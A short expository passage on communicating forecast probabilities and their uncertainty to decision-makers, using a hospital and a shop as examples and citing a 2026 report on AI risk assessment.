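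Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to the people who have to act. A hospital that would lose lives in a cyber attack could then take precautions at a much lower probability than a shop that would lose a day's sales. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that AI risk assessors lack specific guidance on how to present usable estimates without hiding the uncertainty, and warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores". A hospital needs the range of estimates as well as the central one, because it can't tell from the central estimate alone whether a better estimate might change its decision.
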